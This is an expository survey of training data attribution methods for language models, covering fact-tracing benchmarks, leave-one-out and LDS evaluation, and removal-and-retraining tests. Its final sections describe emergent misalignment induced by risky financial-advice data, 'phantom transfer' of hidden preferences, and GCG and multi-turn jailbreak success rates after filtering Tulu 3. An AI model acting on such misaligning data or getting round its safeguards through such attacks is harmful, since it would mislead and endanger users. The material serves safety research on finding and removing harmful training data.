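Akyürek and colleagues proposed fact tracing in 2022 and built two datasets for it. The one with real facts, FTRACE-TREX, uses sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, annotated with the facts they express. The researchers created 1.56 million training examples by hiding either the subject or the object of each fact in a sentence, then trained a model to fill the gap. The queries express the same facts in short template sentences. The 31,479 queries have an average of 83 matching training examples each, counting different gaps in the same sentence separately.

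A model can't have learned a fact from a marked sentence if it could already predict that fact before fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-base, which had already been pretrained on all of Wikipedia, so they kept only facts that it seemed to learn during fine-tuning. The correct answer had to be missing from the model's top three predictions beforehand and rank first afterwards.

Computing gradients for every example would have taken too long, so for each query the gradient and embedding methods ranked a smaller set: all the marked sentences, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 other random examples. This gave them an advantage over BM25, because ranking the full dataset could only have added examples that competed with the marked sentences.

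BM25 keyword search still had the highest MRR, at 0.776. TracIn with gradients scaled to unit length reached 0.624 with checkpoints from pretraining, but only 0.486 with checkpoints from fine-tuning. The model's embeddings reached 0.606 and 0.643, respectively. The methods were much closer on recall@10, with 61% for BM25, 58% for TracIn and 62% for TracIn and embeddings combined. BM25 was therefore better at ranking one correct sentence near the top, but hardly better at finding the rest.

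TracIn did best with the gradients of the model's first layer, so shared words probably helped it too.

For the second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities with four names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". They also varied the wording of the relations, so a training sentence and a query could state the same fact with few words in common. In this test, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten results stated the fact, compared with 52% for BM25 and 97% for the model's embeddings. The result shows that gradients can match facts across different wordings, but because the embeddings did nearly as well, it doesn't show that gradients measure influence.

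### Fact tracing in a full pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues tested attribution on a model's entire pretraining corpus, the English part of the web collection C4. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through its 160 billion tokens. Their facts link two entities, such as Carleton College and the USA, and they used hand-written templates to turn these facts into prompts like "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The largest model completed 32.4% of the prompts correctly, and the smallest 16.3%. The main tests used 5,415 facts, chosen to balance common and rare ones.

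For each fact, the researchers searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of 2.5 stated the fact. They also searched all 365 million passages of C4. C4 has no annotations, so a separate language model judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. In a manual check of 200 passages, the model's judgments had a false-positive rate of 13% and a false-negative rate of 11%.

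The last column of the table again gives the one-step effect, which the researchers call a tail-patch score. It is the average rise in the correct answer's probability after one more training step on each of the top ten documents separately.

| Collection | Method | MRR | Recall@10 | One-step effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.41% |
| | Gecko embeddings | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.31% |
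| | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90% |
| | Marked sentences | – | – | 0.52% |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83% |
| | Gecko embeddings | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54% |
| | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11% |

No method did best on both kinds of measure. BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding documents that state the fact, while TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer at least twice as much. TrackStar still found a supporting passage among its top ten results, out of 365 million passages, for about half the facts.

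Even the marked sentences, which all state the fact, had a smaller effect than TrackStar's results. The difference isn't due to list length. When Chang and colleagues used only one sentence per fact, the effect was 0.89% for marked sentences, 0.81% for BM25 and 1.90% for TrackStar. The pattern also held with two other sets of prompt templates.

The retrieval test favours keyword search, just as the one-step test favours gradient methods. If an abstract was annotated as containing a fact, Chang and colleagues counted any sentence in it that named both entities as stating the fact, even if that sentence was not itself annotated with it. They acknowledge that this slightly biases the labels towards sentences that share words with the query, but without it they would have missed many correct sentences.

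Compressing the gradients may also limit TrackStar's performance. In the smaller models, its scores had nearly stopped improving at 65,536 values per gradient, but in the largest model they were still rising. The compressed gradients for C4 already took up 87 terabytes at that size, so the researchers did not try larger ones.

TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and over the course of pretraining. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on documents that state a fact. This is plausible, but MRR measures only how high those documents rank. It would also rise if better models represented facts more distinctly, making the gradients of two texts about the same fact easier to match.

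### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues then classified TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each fact by how they related to it. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the results stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all facts, 62% of results contained at least part of the answer.

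The top-ranked passages for individual queries suggest several ways in which a passage could affect an answer without stating it:

- It can show the same relation between other entities. For the prompt that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top result explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.
- It can link a similar name with the answer. For the prompt that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, the top result was a genealogical note about a Lars Johan Larsson.
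- It can make the answer more likely in general. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one result was a page that kept repeating that an entry was available in English.
- It can support an inference. For the prompt that the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema spoke Dutch, the top result gave his birthplace as Amsterdam.

The Gerlaw page's influence is probably not specific, because any page about what a town is named after might have helped with Disneyland as much. The page about van Scheltema, however, supports the answer "Dutch" for this particular person, yet a strict fact-tracing test counts it as a failure.

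Some results had no apparent connection with the fact. For the prompt about Cadillac beginning in Detroit, the top result was a page about a comics and gaming podcast. Chang and colleagues often found long or repetitive passages among such results. They suspect that weak matches add up when a method sums gradients over a whole passage.

For facts with more than 10,000 matching passages, a smaller share of the results stated the fact. One possible reason is that the template sometimes produced meaningless queries, such as one about the country where "City" is located. Another is that the model learns very common facts early, so its final gradients for them may be small. For the prompt that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top result was a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The Curie query could have the same problem if her birthplace is common enough in the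 corpus.

The dataset's list of correct answers is also incomplete. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 1,592 answers that the dataset counted as wrong, and for 28.5% of them it found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these were alternative correct answers. For instance, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model called him an actor, but he is both.

### Facts and procedures

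In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with mathematics problems, using Cohere's Command R models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The answer to a factual question can appear word for word in the training data, while the answer to a new mathematics problem may not. A model could still learn how to solve the new problem from documents about other problems.

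They used EK-FAC influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. Each query included the model's full answer with its written steps. The researchers then searched the top 500 documents, or 0.01% of the sample, for the answers:

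| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, a full answer could also be spread over several documents, one for each step. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found a document outside the top 500 that answered an individual step, so the answers missing from the top 500 weren't simply absent from the sample.

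The factual answers often appeared in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, so keyword search might have missed some of them. The larger model's lower percentage doesn't necessarily contradict the trend with scale in Chang and colleagues' results, because the two models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions, and Ruis and colleagues describe the larger model's questions as more obscure. One was what year the Beinecke Library opened. The sample was also only a small part of the pretraining data, so it may not have contained an influential document for every fact.

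Ruis and colleagues correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between every pair of questions to find out what the reasoning questions had in common. Scores were usually positively correlated when two questions required the same procedure with different numbers. This held for three of the four combinations of model and task, and the correlation was strongest for slope questions in the larger model. Scores were uncorrelated for most pairs of factual questions and most pairs of reasoning questions from different tasks.

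All three tasks belong to elementary mathematics, so a shared subject doesn't explain the correlations. The documents suggest that a shared procedure does. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line.

Shared wording is harder to rule out. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation, so the wording of the questions is not the main cause. But the answers to the control questions presumably lacked worked steps, which look similar across slope problems, so this control can't rule out the wording of the steps. The researchers attribute some of the correlation to the format of these steps and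 most of it to the procedure. A stricter control would keep the procedure and change how the model writes out the steps.

If the interpretation is right, a page that explains slopes does influence these answers, but it influences the answers to all slope questions about equally. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents also tended to influence reasoning answers less than factual ones. This fits the idea that models learn a procedure from many sources.

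Ruis and colleagues also acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents the sample missed, in which case the experiment compared only minor influences. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the top documents were so relevant. As with other lists of plausible documents, though, relevance is weaker evidence than a measured effect would be. Their experiment also left out the influence of the fine-tuning data, which taught the models to follow instructions.

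### Why the benchmarks disagree

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that earlier fact-tracing tests favour keyword search because the marked documents share so many words with the queries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* had the same problem: BM25, a keyword-search method, almost perfectly found the documents that stated its invented facts.

Their alternative test plants false answers. They chose 20 answers, such as "Italy", and replaced the correct answer in half of the training examples with another, such as "Canada". One fine-tuning example then gave Canada as the country of origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese. The queries are new questions to which the fine-tuned model consistently gave the planted answer, such as "Canada" for where Pietro Ferrero died. The table gives recall@50 for this test and for a set of 285 facts from FTRACE. The hidden-state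 method compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

| Test | Model | BM25 | Hidden states | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE facts | Pythia-1B | 0.780 | 0.120 | 0.226 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.858 | 0.450 | 0.129 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.370 | 0.257 |
| Planted answers | Pythia-1B | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.493 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.236 | 0.552 | 0.584 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 |

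Gradients beat BM25 on planted answers in all three models, but only tied with hidden states in the largest. Their advantage also depended on scaling the gradients to unit length. Without this scaling, recall in the largest model fell from 0.626 to 0.226.

The two tests also define a correct document differently. In FTRACE, a correct document states the queried fact. In the test with planted answers, the correct documents appear to be all the examples with the same false replacement. The sentence about the cheese would then count as correct for the question about Ferrero, though it contains nothing about him. BM25 has little to match besides "Canada", while gradient methods can benefit from similar prediction errors on that word.

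The planted-answer test is therefore closer to tracing a learned habit of replacing one answer with another than to tracing a fact. That habit is a legitimate target for attribution, since the model did learn it from the planted examples. But a method could partly succeed by returning every example with the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues tested such a baseline on FTRACE-TREX, where it reached an MRR of only 0.145. Planted answers may be much easier to find by the answer word alone, so the same baseline would be useful here.

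Small changes in wording can weaken keyword search even on real facts. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that paraphrasing the FTRACE-TREX queries sharply lowered BM25's precision and recall. BM25 also retrieved documents that contradicted the query. The gradient method TracIn missed supporting sentences in which a different word was hidden. *FASTTRACK* suggests that examples with the same hidden word have similar gradients, so TracIn may have matched the answer rather than the fact.

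The number and kind of distractors matter as much as the wording. TRAK reached an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 distractors per query, but only 0.001 when it searched the full set of 19.6 million sentences. A test with few distractors can make a method look usable when it would fail in a real search.

Jiao and colleagues tested the effect of more similar distractors in a separate experiment on unsafe training data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, then added around 100 examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.57 to 0.44 for gradient cosine and from 0.99 to 0.59 for hidden states. It barely changed for a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, from 0.83 to 0.82. The refusals resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style but teach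 the opposite behaviour, so both attribution scores evidently depend partly on that resemblance.

### Stating a fact and affecting the answer

A document that states a fact can rank highly even if the model never learned the fact. Chang and colleagues used the correct answer in every query, including those the model got wrong. TrackStar's MRR was 0.358 for facts the model stated correctly and 0.379 for facts it got wrong. If finding a statement of a fact meant finding where the model had learned it, one would expect a clearly higher MRR for the facts it knew. The high ranks of documents for the other facts therefore don't show that those documents taught the model the answer, though they may have raised the probability of the correct answer without making it the model's most likely one.

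A method with good recall can still find documents that matter little, because a widely repeated fact such as Curie's birthplace has many other sources.

Jiao and colleagues compared retrieval with the effect of removing documents. In the planted-answer test on Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states and gradient cosine had nearly the same recall. But after retraining without each method's top ten examples per planted answer, the model still gave the planted answer to 20% of the queries for hidden states and 1% for gradient cosine. Retraining itself may have caused part of the drop, because the original model always answered these queries with the planted word, and the test didn't include random removal for comparison. Retraining would affect both methods, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

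The FTRACE facts provide an example in the other direction. In the same model, LESS found only 3.6% of the marked documents in its top 50, compared with 87% for BM25. Yet after retraining without LESS's top ten examples, the model got 29% of the answers correct, compared with 39% without BM25's top ten. Documents scored as mistakes on the benchmark evidently affected the model's answers more than many of those scored as correct.

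## Testing attribution by removing documents and retraining

Leave-one-out retraining can, at least in principle, measure a document's effect on the model, which can't be determined from labels that mark which documents state a fact. Besides the compute it requires, the main obstacle is chance variation between training runs, which can hide the effect of a single document.

Suppose the probability of "Warsaw" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and deleting the statement of Curie's birthplace really lowers it by 0.1 points. If we train n models with the statement and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

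2 × √(2/n)

With one run of each kind, this is 2.8 points, or 28 times the effect. Reducing it to 0.05 points, half the effect, would take 3,200 runs of each kind.

Real effects can be just as hard to detect. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports a statistical test on a network trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. The test covered 100 training images and 10 test images, using 50 versions of the model (five checkpoints from each of ten random seeds). The leave-one-out effects had an average p-value of 0.76, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

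The effects do exist, however. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small network trained on data about concrete. Its leave-one-out effects at first seemed unrelated to the predicted ones, but averaging over a very large number of seeds showed that the predictions were rather good.

Giving both runs the same initial parameters and the same order of documents cancels some of the noise. Li and colleagues did this in their leave-one-out check of LoRIF, which still took 2,550 training runs for 50 deletions.

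### Predicting the outcome for random subsets

Leaving out many documents at once has a larger effect, which is easier to measure. Park and colleagues based the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on this idea. For one query, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, such as half the documents.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
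3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in that subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the m predictions and the m outputs.

If τᵢ is the score of document i and f(S) is the output of a model trained on subset S, then

LDS = rank correlation of f(Sⱼ) with Σ τᵢ over the documents i in Sⱼ, for j = 1, …, m

The reported figure is an average over many queries. Park and colleagues suggest that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough. The earlier problem returns if each subset leaves out only one example, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the LDS falls sharply in that case.

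Chance also lowers the LDS when the subsets are smaller. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. Let λ be the variance that comes from chance in training, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. If ρ is the correlation with noise-free outputs and researchers average R runs per subset, the expected correlation is

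ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

The formula holds for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation was at most about 0.02 away from it in their experiments. The table applies it to a perfect method, with ρ = 1, using their estimates of λ for a typical query:

| Model and data | λ | Highest score, one run per subset | Highest score, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
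| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An LDS of 0.4 could therefore be poor for GPT-2 and close to the maximum for the image network. The factor is the same for every method tested on the same retrained models, so it shouldn't change which method comes first. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. They needed two to five times fewer training runs to estimate the usual five-run score equally well.

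Noise only partly explains the low LDS values in the literature. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) never got an LDS above about 0.21 on ImageNet, a large image collection, and they blame the attribution methods as well as chance. In the same experiment, attribution scores computed from a model 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's outputs almost as well, with an LDS of 0.19.

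### How a topical score can get a high LDS

A method can get a high LDS by recognising the topic, even without noise. Suppose ten documents about Marie Curie affect the model's output on a query. The one that states her birthplace has an effect of 2, and the other nine have an effect of 1 each, so half of the first document's effect is specific to it. A purely topical method gives all ten a score of 1 and every other document 0.

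Assume that effects add up and that each document has the same independent chance of being in a subset. If v is the variance that one document's presence contributes, then:

- the covariance of output and prediction is (2 × 1 + 9 × 1 × 1) v = 11v;
- the variance of the output is (2² + 9 × 1²) v = 13v;
- the variance of the prediction is 10v.

The correlation is 11/√(13 × 10), or about 0.96, even though the method gives the statement the same score as a page about Curie's marriage. A second method that gives the statement a score of 1 and everything else 0 would have a correlation of only 2/√13, or about 0.55.

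The LDS is correct here, because the output depends mostly on how many Curie documents a subset contains. But someone looking for the source of "Warsaw" would prefer the second method. One remedy would be to compare only subsets with equal numbers of documents on the topic. If every subset contained five of the ten, the output would be 6 with the statement and 5 without it. The topical method would predict 5 for every subset, so its predictions would not distinguish them, while the second method would rank the subsets perfectly.

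Adding up individual scores also cannot capture joint effects, as when removing either of two copies of the statement has no effect, but removing both does. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that quite different patterns of joint effects can produce the same individual scores, and so the same predictions in an LDS test.

### A text encoder that competes with gradients

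If a method can score well on the LDS by knowing which kinds of text help which queries, it might not need to compute any gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a method, AirRep, in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They trained GTE-Small, an existing embedding model with 30 million parameters, on the results of actual fine-tuning runs.

AirRep's training data came from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and measuring the loss on other examples. AirRep learned to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a given query. It scores a subset by a weighted average of the similarities between the subset's examples and the query, with more weight on the examples whose similarity is most strongly positive or negative.

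Sun and colleagues then measured the LDS on data that AirRep had not trained on. The averages below cover four datasets, including FLAN, a collection of 66 language tasks, and SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe answers:

| Method | What it compares | FLAN | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GTE-Small | Embeddings | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
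| LESS | Gradients | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LoGra | Gradients | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| AirRep | Trained embeddings | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

On SafeRLHF, keyword matching and untrained embeddings did about as well as gradients, so an LDS of 0.27 on that dataset is not evidence that a method measures more than resemblance. On FLAN, the same two baselines scored close to zero. Ordinary resemblance therefore doesn't always produce a good LDS, and the gradients clearly added something on that dataset.

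AirRep had an advantage over the gradient methods because it could weight the examples in a subset unequally. Without this weighting, its average was 0.20, only slightly above LoGra's. Adding similar weights to LoGra hardly helped.

AirRep seems to have learned to better recognize which texts belong to the same task. In a separate test on FLAN, its top match came from the query's own task 86% of the time, compared with 51% for untrained GTE-Small and 85% for LoGra. AirRep never uses the model under study, so it would give the same scores for two models that had learned from the same documents in different ways. Yet it worked about as well as the best gradient methods for Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. A method can therefore achieve a good LDS using general patterns in how training on one text helps a model with another, learned from a much smaller model.

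This makes AirRep attractive for choosing training data, where it performed about as well as gradients with much less computation. Sun and colleagues estimate that a version of AirRep trained on a smaller set of about 100,000 examples is faster than LoGra when processing more than about 475,000 examples, even counting the initial fine-tuning runs. The evidence that AirRep can trace one answer to one document is much weaker, because random subsets mostly test broader effects.

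### Removing the top-ranked documents

In a removal test, researchers delete only the documents a method ranks highest, then retrain the model. Park and colleagues ran an early removal test on FTRACE-TREX, a fact-tracing dataset of Wikipedia sentences. On the usual retrieval measure, mean reciprocal rank, BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. The team suspected the benchmark was flawed and checked by retraining.

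*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* reports a test on 50 queries that mT5-small answered correctly after fine-tuning. The model was fine-tuned again on three reduced datasets, eight times each. Accuracy on the 50 queries fell by 34% without the examples TRAK had ranked highest, by 12% without the examples labeled as stating the facts, and by 10% without the examples BM25 selected.

Park and colleagues offer several explanations. A model may combine facts. For example, it could work out which country the largest pyramid is in from the sentences "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is in Egypt", though neither is enough alone. It may also pick up a pattern, and call someone from Korea "Korean" after training on text in which a person from Bulgaria is described as Bulgarian. Park and colleagues accept that the benchmark may contain labelling errors, but doubt that these explain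 such a large gap.

The first of the experiment's two weaknesses was its baseline. The 50 queries were chosen because the original model got them right, so its accuracy on them was 100% and a retrained model couldn't improve on that. Without a model retrained on the full data, the test can't show how much of each drop came from removing documents. The later test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* included this control.

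The number of deleted examples also differed between methods. The original procedure removed the top 500 examples for each fact. Because these lists overlap to different degrees, the same procedure would have removed between 4,800 and 18,200 examples in the later runs, depending on the method. With equal numbers and a retrained baseline, removing the examples selected by TRAK's log-odds version still lowered accuracy more than removing those selected by BM25.

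Park and colleagues used a stronger comparison in a second experiment. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and tried to stop them from matching one image with its caption by removing 400 training pairs, less than 0.5% of the data. Removing the pairs TRAK selected lowered the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36, while removing the nearest neighbours according to CLIP's own embeddings lowered it by 0.11. Removing the pairs TracIn selected had no significant effect. These results are averages over 100 image-caption pairs, with ten training runs for each removal.

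The nearest neighbours serve as a baseline for how much of the effect resemblance can explain. Removing the images TRAK selected had about three times the effect of removing the nearest neighbours, which is good evidence that TRAK found more than similar images.

### Why random removal is a weak control

Many removal tests compare a method only with random deletion. This is a sensible minimum, since it checks whether the effect comes simply from having less data. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) uses this comparison for image generators, removing the top 2% of training items for each of 20 generated images, up to 40% of the data in total.

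But random deletion often changes almost nothing. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) studies which training subjects affect the gap between patients and healthy people in models that estimate a person's age from medical data. For type 2 diabetes, the standardised gap was 0.601 before removal, 0.603 after removing a random quarter of the training subjects, and 0.595 after removing half. Removing nearly any systematic selection of data would have a larger effect.

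In a large corpus, randomly chosen documents have little to do with the query. A keyword search for "Curie" would beat random removal on the Curie query, and so would a method that merely found all the quizzes. Comparing a method with random removal therefore can't show whether it found the particular documents that mattered within the topic.

A topic-matched control can separate the two. For each document that the method removes, we choose another with the same subject, format and approximate length that the method did not rank highly. We delete these instead and retrain. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about scientists' lives correctly, and we get the following results:

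| Documents removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None, retrained | 80% | – |
| Highest attribution scores | 62% | 18 points |
| Same number at random | 79% | 1 point |
| Same number, matched by topic and format | 66% | 14 points |

Removing the attributed documents causes an 18-point drop, 17 points more than removing random documents. Removing other documents on the same topics causes a 14-point drop, so only the remaining 4 points are evidence of specific influence.

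Detecting a difference this small requires repeated runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points with one run of each kind and 1 point with eight of each. Drawing several matched sets would also help, since one set might contain an unusually important document.

Choosing the control documents takes judgement. If they also gave Curie's birthplace, deleting them would remove the same information, and the comparison would hide real influence. If they were about physicists in general, the comparison would still include some of the effect of topic. The corpus must also contain enough pages on Curie, because if the attribution method selects nearly all of them, too few are left to use as controls.

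Existing studies mostly use lexical or embedding baselines instead. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, models retrained without the method's top documents had consistently higher loss on the generated text than models retrained without the documents chosen by BM25, Gecko embeddings or TrackStar. This is a harder test than random removal, but it is not a matched control, because BM25 and Gecko choose the documents closest to the query, which may include influential ones that the gradient method also found.

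Another way to hold the topic constant is to edit documents. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) give a general procedure in *Rewriting History*. They choose test questions on which the model shows a behaviour at some point in pretraining, find matching documents in the data it was just trained on, change those documents, and repeat only that portion of training from the previous checkpoint. This takes much less compute than training from the beginning.

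To study gender bias, for instance, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. The profession, length and most of the wording stay the same, so any change in the model is hard to attribute to the topic. They also altered documents related to factual questions, which they found by looking for pairs of names that occur together or by using a search engine. They conclude that current ways of finding relevant documents do not fully explain a model's abilities and biases. However, they searched only one portion of the pretraining data, so what the model had learned earlier could explain some of the abilities and biases that remained.

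### Filtering the data that turned OLMo 3 into an assistant

Attribution can fail even against the weak control. In 2026, four researchers tried to remove ordinary assistant habits from OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They started with the model after mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, and fine-tuned LoRA adapters on a 1% sample of OLMo's instruction data, about 25,000 examples. Retraining took little compute, so they could do it repeatedly.

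The researchers looked for behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning. These included telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold text and refusing requests. They tested each behaviour with 100 questions, and another language model scored the answers.

The researchers then ranked the training examples using four kinds of method: EK-FAC, a linear probe on the model's activations, changes in activations during fine-tuning, and a language model prompted to rate each example's likely influence. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. For most behaviours, no method did reliably better than random removal, and some did worse. For the both-sides habit, they removed data in successive steps using the language model's ratings, and the habit declined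 at about the same rate as under random removal.

Refusal was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and adding the top-ranked examples to a dataset that otherwise contained only coding problems restored it. Refusals are short, distinctive and easy to recognise, so removing them doesn't require a method that measures influence.

The researchers had first checked the methods on emergent misalignment, where they knew which data was bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and each method removed half of the 12,000:

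| Method | Misaligned answers | Risky examples removed | Harmless examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.72% | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 13.94% | 3,019 | 2,981 |
| EK-FAC | 12.15% | 4,249 | 1,751 |
| Change in activations | 6.14% | 4,058 | 1,942 |
| Probe | 2.65% | 4,583 | 1,417 |
| Language-model judge | 0.00% | 5,837 | 163 |
| Known labels | 0.00% | 6,000 | 0 |

They took this as a sign that the methods work on simpler problems. That seems right for the judge and the probe, but not for EK-FAC, the only gradient-based method in the table, which was 1.8 points better than random removal. With 800 answers per model, that difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling, before counting any variation between training runs. The failure on OLMo 3 is therefore more informative about the other methods than about gradient-based ones, which had not clearly passed the easier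 test.

EK-FAC also removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but retraining after its removals left twice as many misaligned answers. Counting the bad examples a method finds is evidently an imperfect substitute for retraining.

The researchers favour the explanation that fine-tuning did not teach most of these habits. Mid-training had already included instruction data and worked reasoning, and fine-tuning may only have moved the model into an assistant role it had learned there. Training on coding problems alone, or on reasoning problems alone, also produced many of the habits, which supports this explanation. When the researchers gave the mid-trained model the start of an assistant's answer, it often continued with the behaviour in question.

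Alternatively, every example may contribute a little to the habit. An accurate attribution method would then give all the examples similar scores, and removing the top 10% would weaken the habit no more than removing a random 10%. A removal test can therefore fail either because the ranking is wrong or because no small group of documents is responsible.

The first explanation fits the habit of validating feelings poorly. In the test with partly written answers, fine-tuning seemed to have taught only two behaviours, refusal and validating feelings, but filtering removed only refusal. Starting from the model before mid-training didn't settle the matter. After four times as much training, that model showed mostly the same behaviours, though training on a narrow dataset now produced fewer of the assistant habits than training on the full mixture.

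Readers questioned both the explanation and one of the results. One compared the finding with "phantom transfer", in which a model picks up a preference even after researchers remove every example that seems to express it. This reader suspected that the features that evoke a persona are spread through the text in ways people can't interpret. One of the researchers thought subtle meaning was a more likely cause of phantom transfer. For example, an expert on Catholicism might notice that every document slightly favours it.

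Another reader disputed the result on bold text. The researchers had removed the bold markers from the training examples and found that the model used bold as often as before. In the reader's quick replication, the model used less bold when the markers were removed from the right data and not only from the coding examples. The reader also found that the model used bold much more before fine-tuning than the researchers had reported, perhaps because the questions were different, and warned that the replication might be wrong. In reply to another comment, the researchers agreed that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

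### Removing data that weakens safety

Filtering by gradients worked better in a much larger safety experiment. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, for examples that make models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, stores gradients as LoRIF does but leaves out the curvature correction and uses only the last four blocks of the network. It processed all 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs.

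Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF as queries. They grouped these answers into clusters, scored each training example against the nearest cluster, and removed the highest-scoring 20% to make a dataset called SafeTulu. They computed the gradients with a small Qwen model, then fine-tuned four other models three times each. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The contrastive method subtracts similarity to safe answers from similarity to unsafe answers to the same prompts.

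| Model | No removal | Random | Language-model judge | Contrastive gradients | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model, and also under a second attack that spans several turns of conversation. General abilities stayed about the same. Retraining therefore confirmed that removing this 20% of the data made the models harder to attack. The headline 22% reduction is relative, or about 11 percentage points for Qwen.

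It is less clear whether the method found the examples that had weakened safety. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two collections of safety data, were among the most heavily filtered parts of Tulu 3, losing 41% and 39% of their examples. One of the removed examples was a short refusal of a request about illegal pornography. These texts cover the same subjects as the unsafe answers used as queries but show the opposite behaviour, so topical resemblance probably helped to select them. By contrast, only 8% of NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, was in the top 20%.

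The contrastive method should cancel much of that shared subject, because its safe and unsafe answers respond to the same prompts. It lowered attack success far less than SafeTulu did. This could mean that some of SafeTulu's benefit came from what the contrast removes, but the two methods also differ in how they combine the queries.

Examples with Python error messages were also overrepresented among those removed from NuminaMath, as were simple requests for a Python function among those removed from another collection. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general tendency to comply. They stress that these patterns are only suggestive, and they did not retrain without each kind of example separately.

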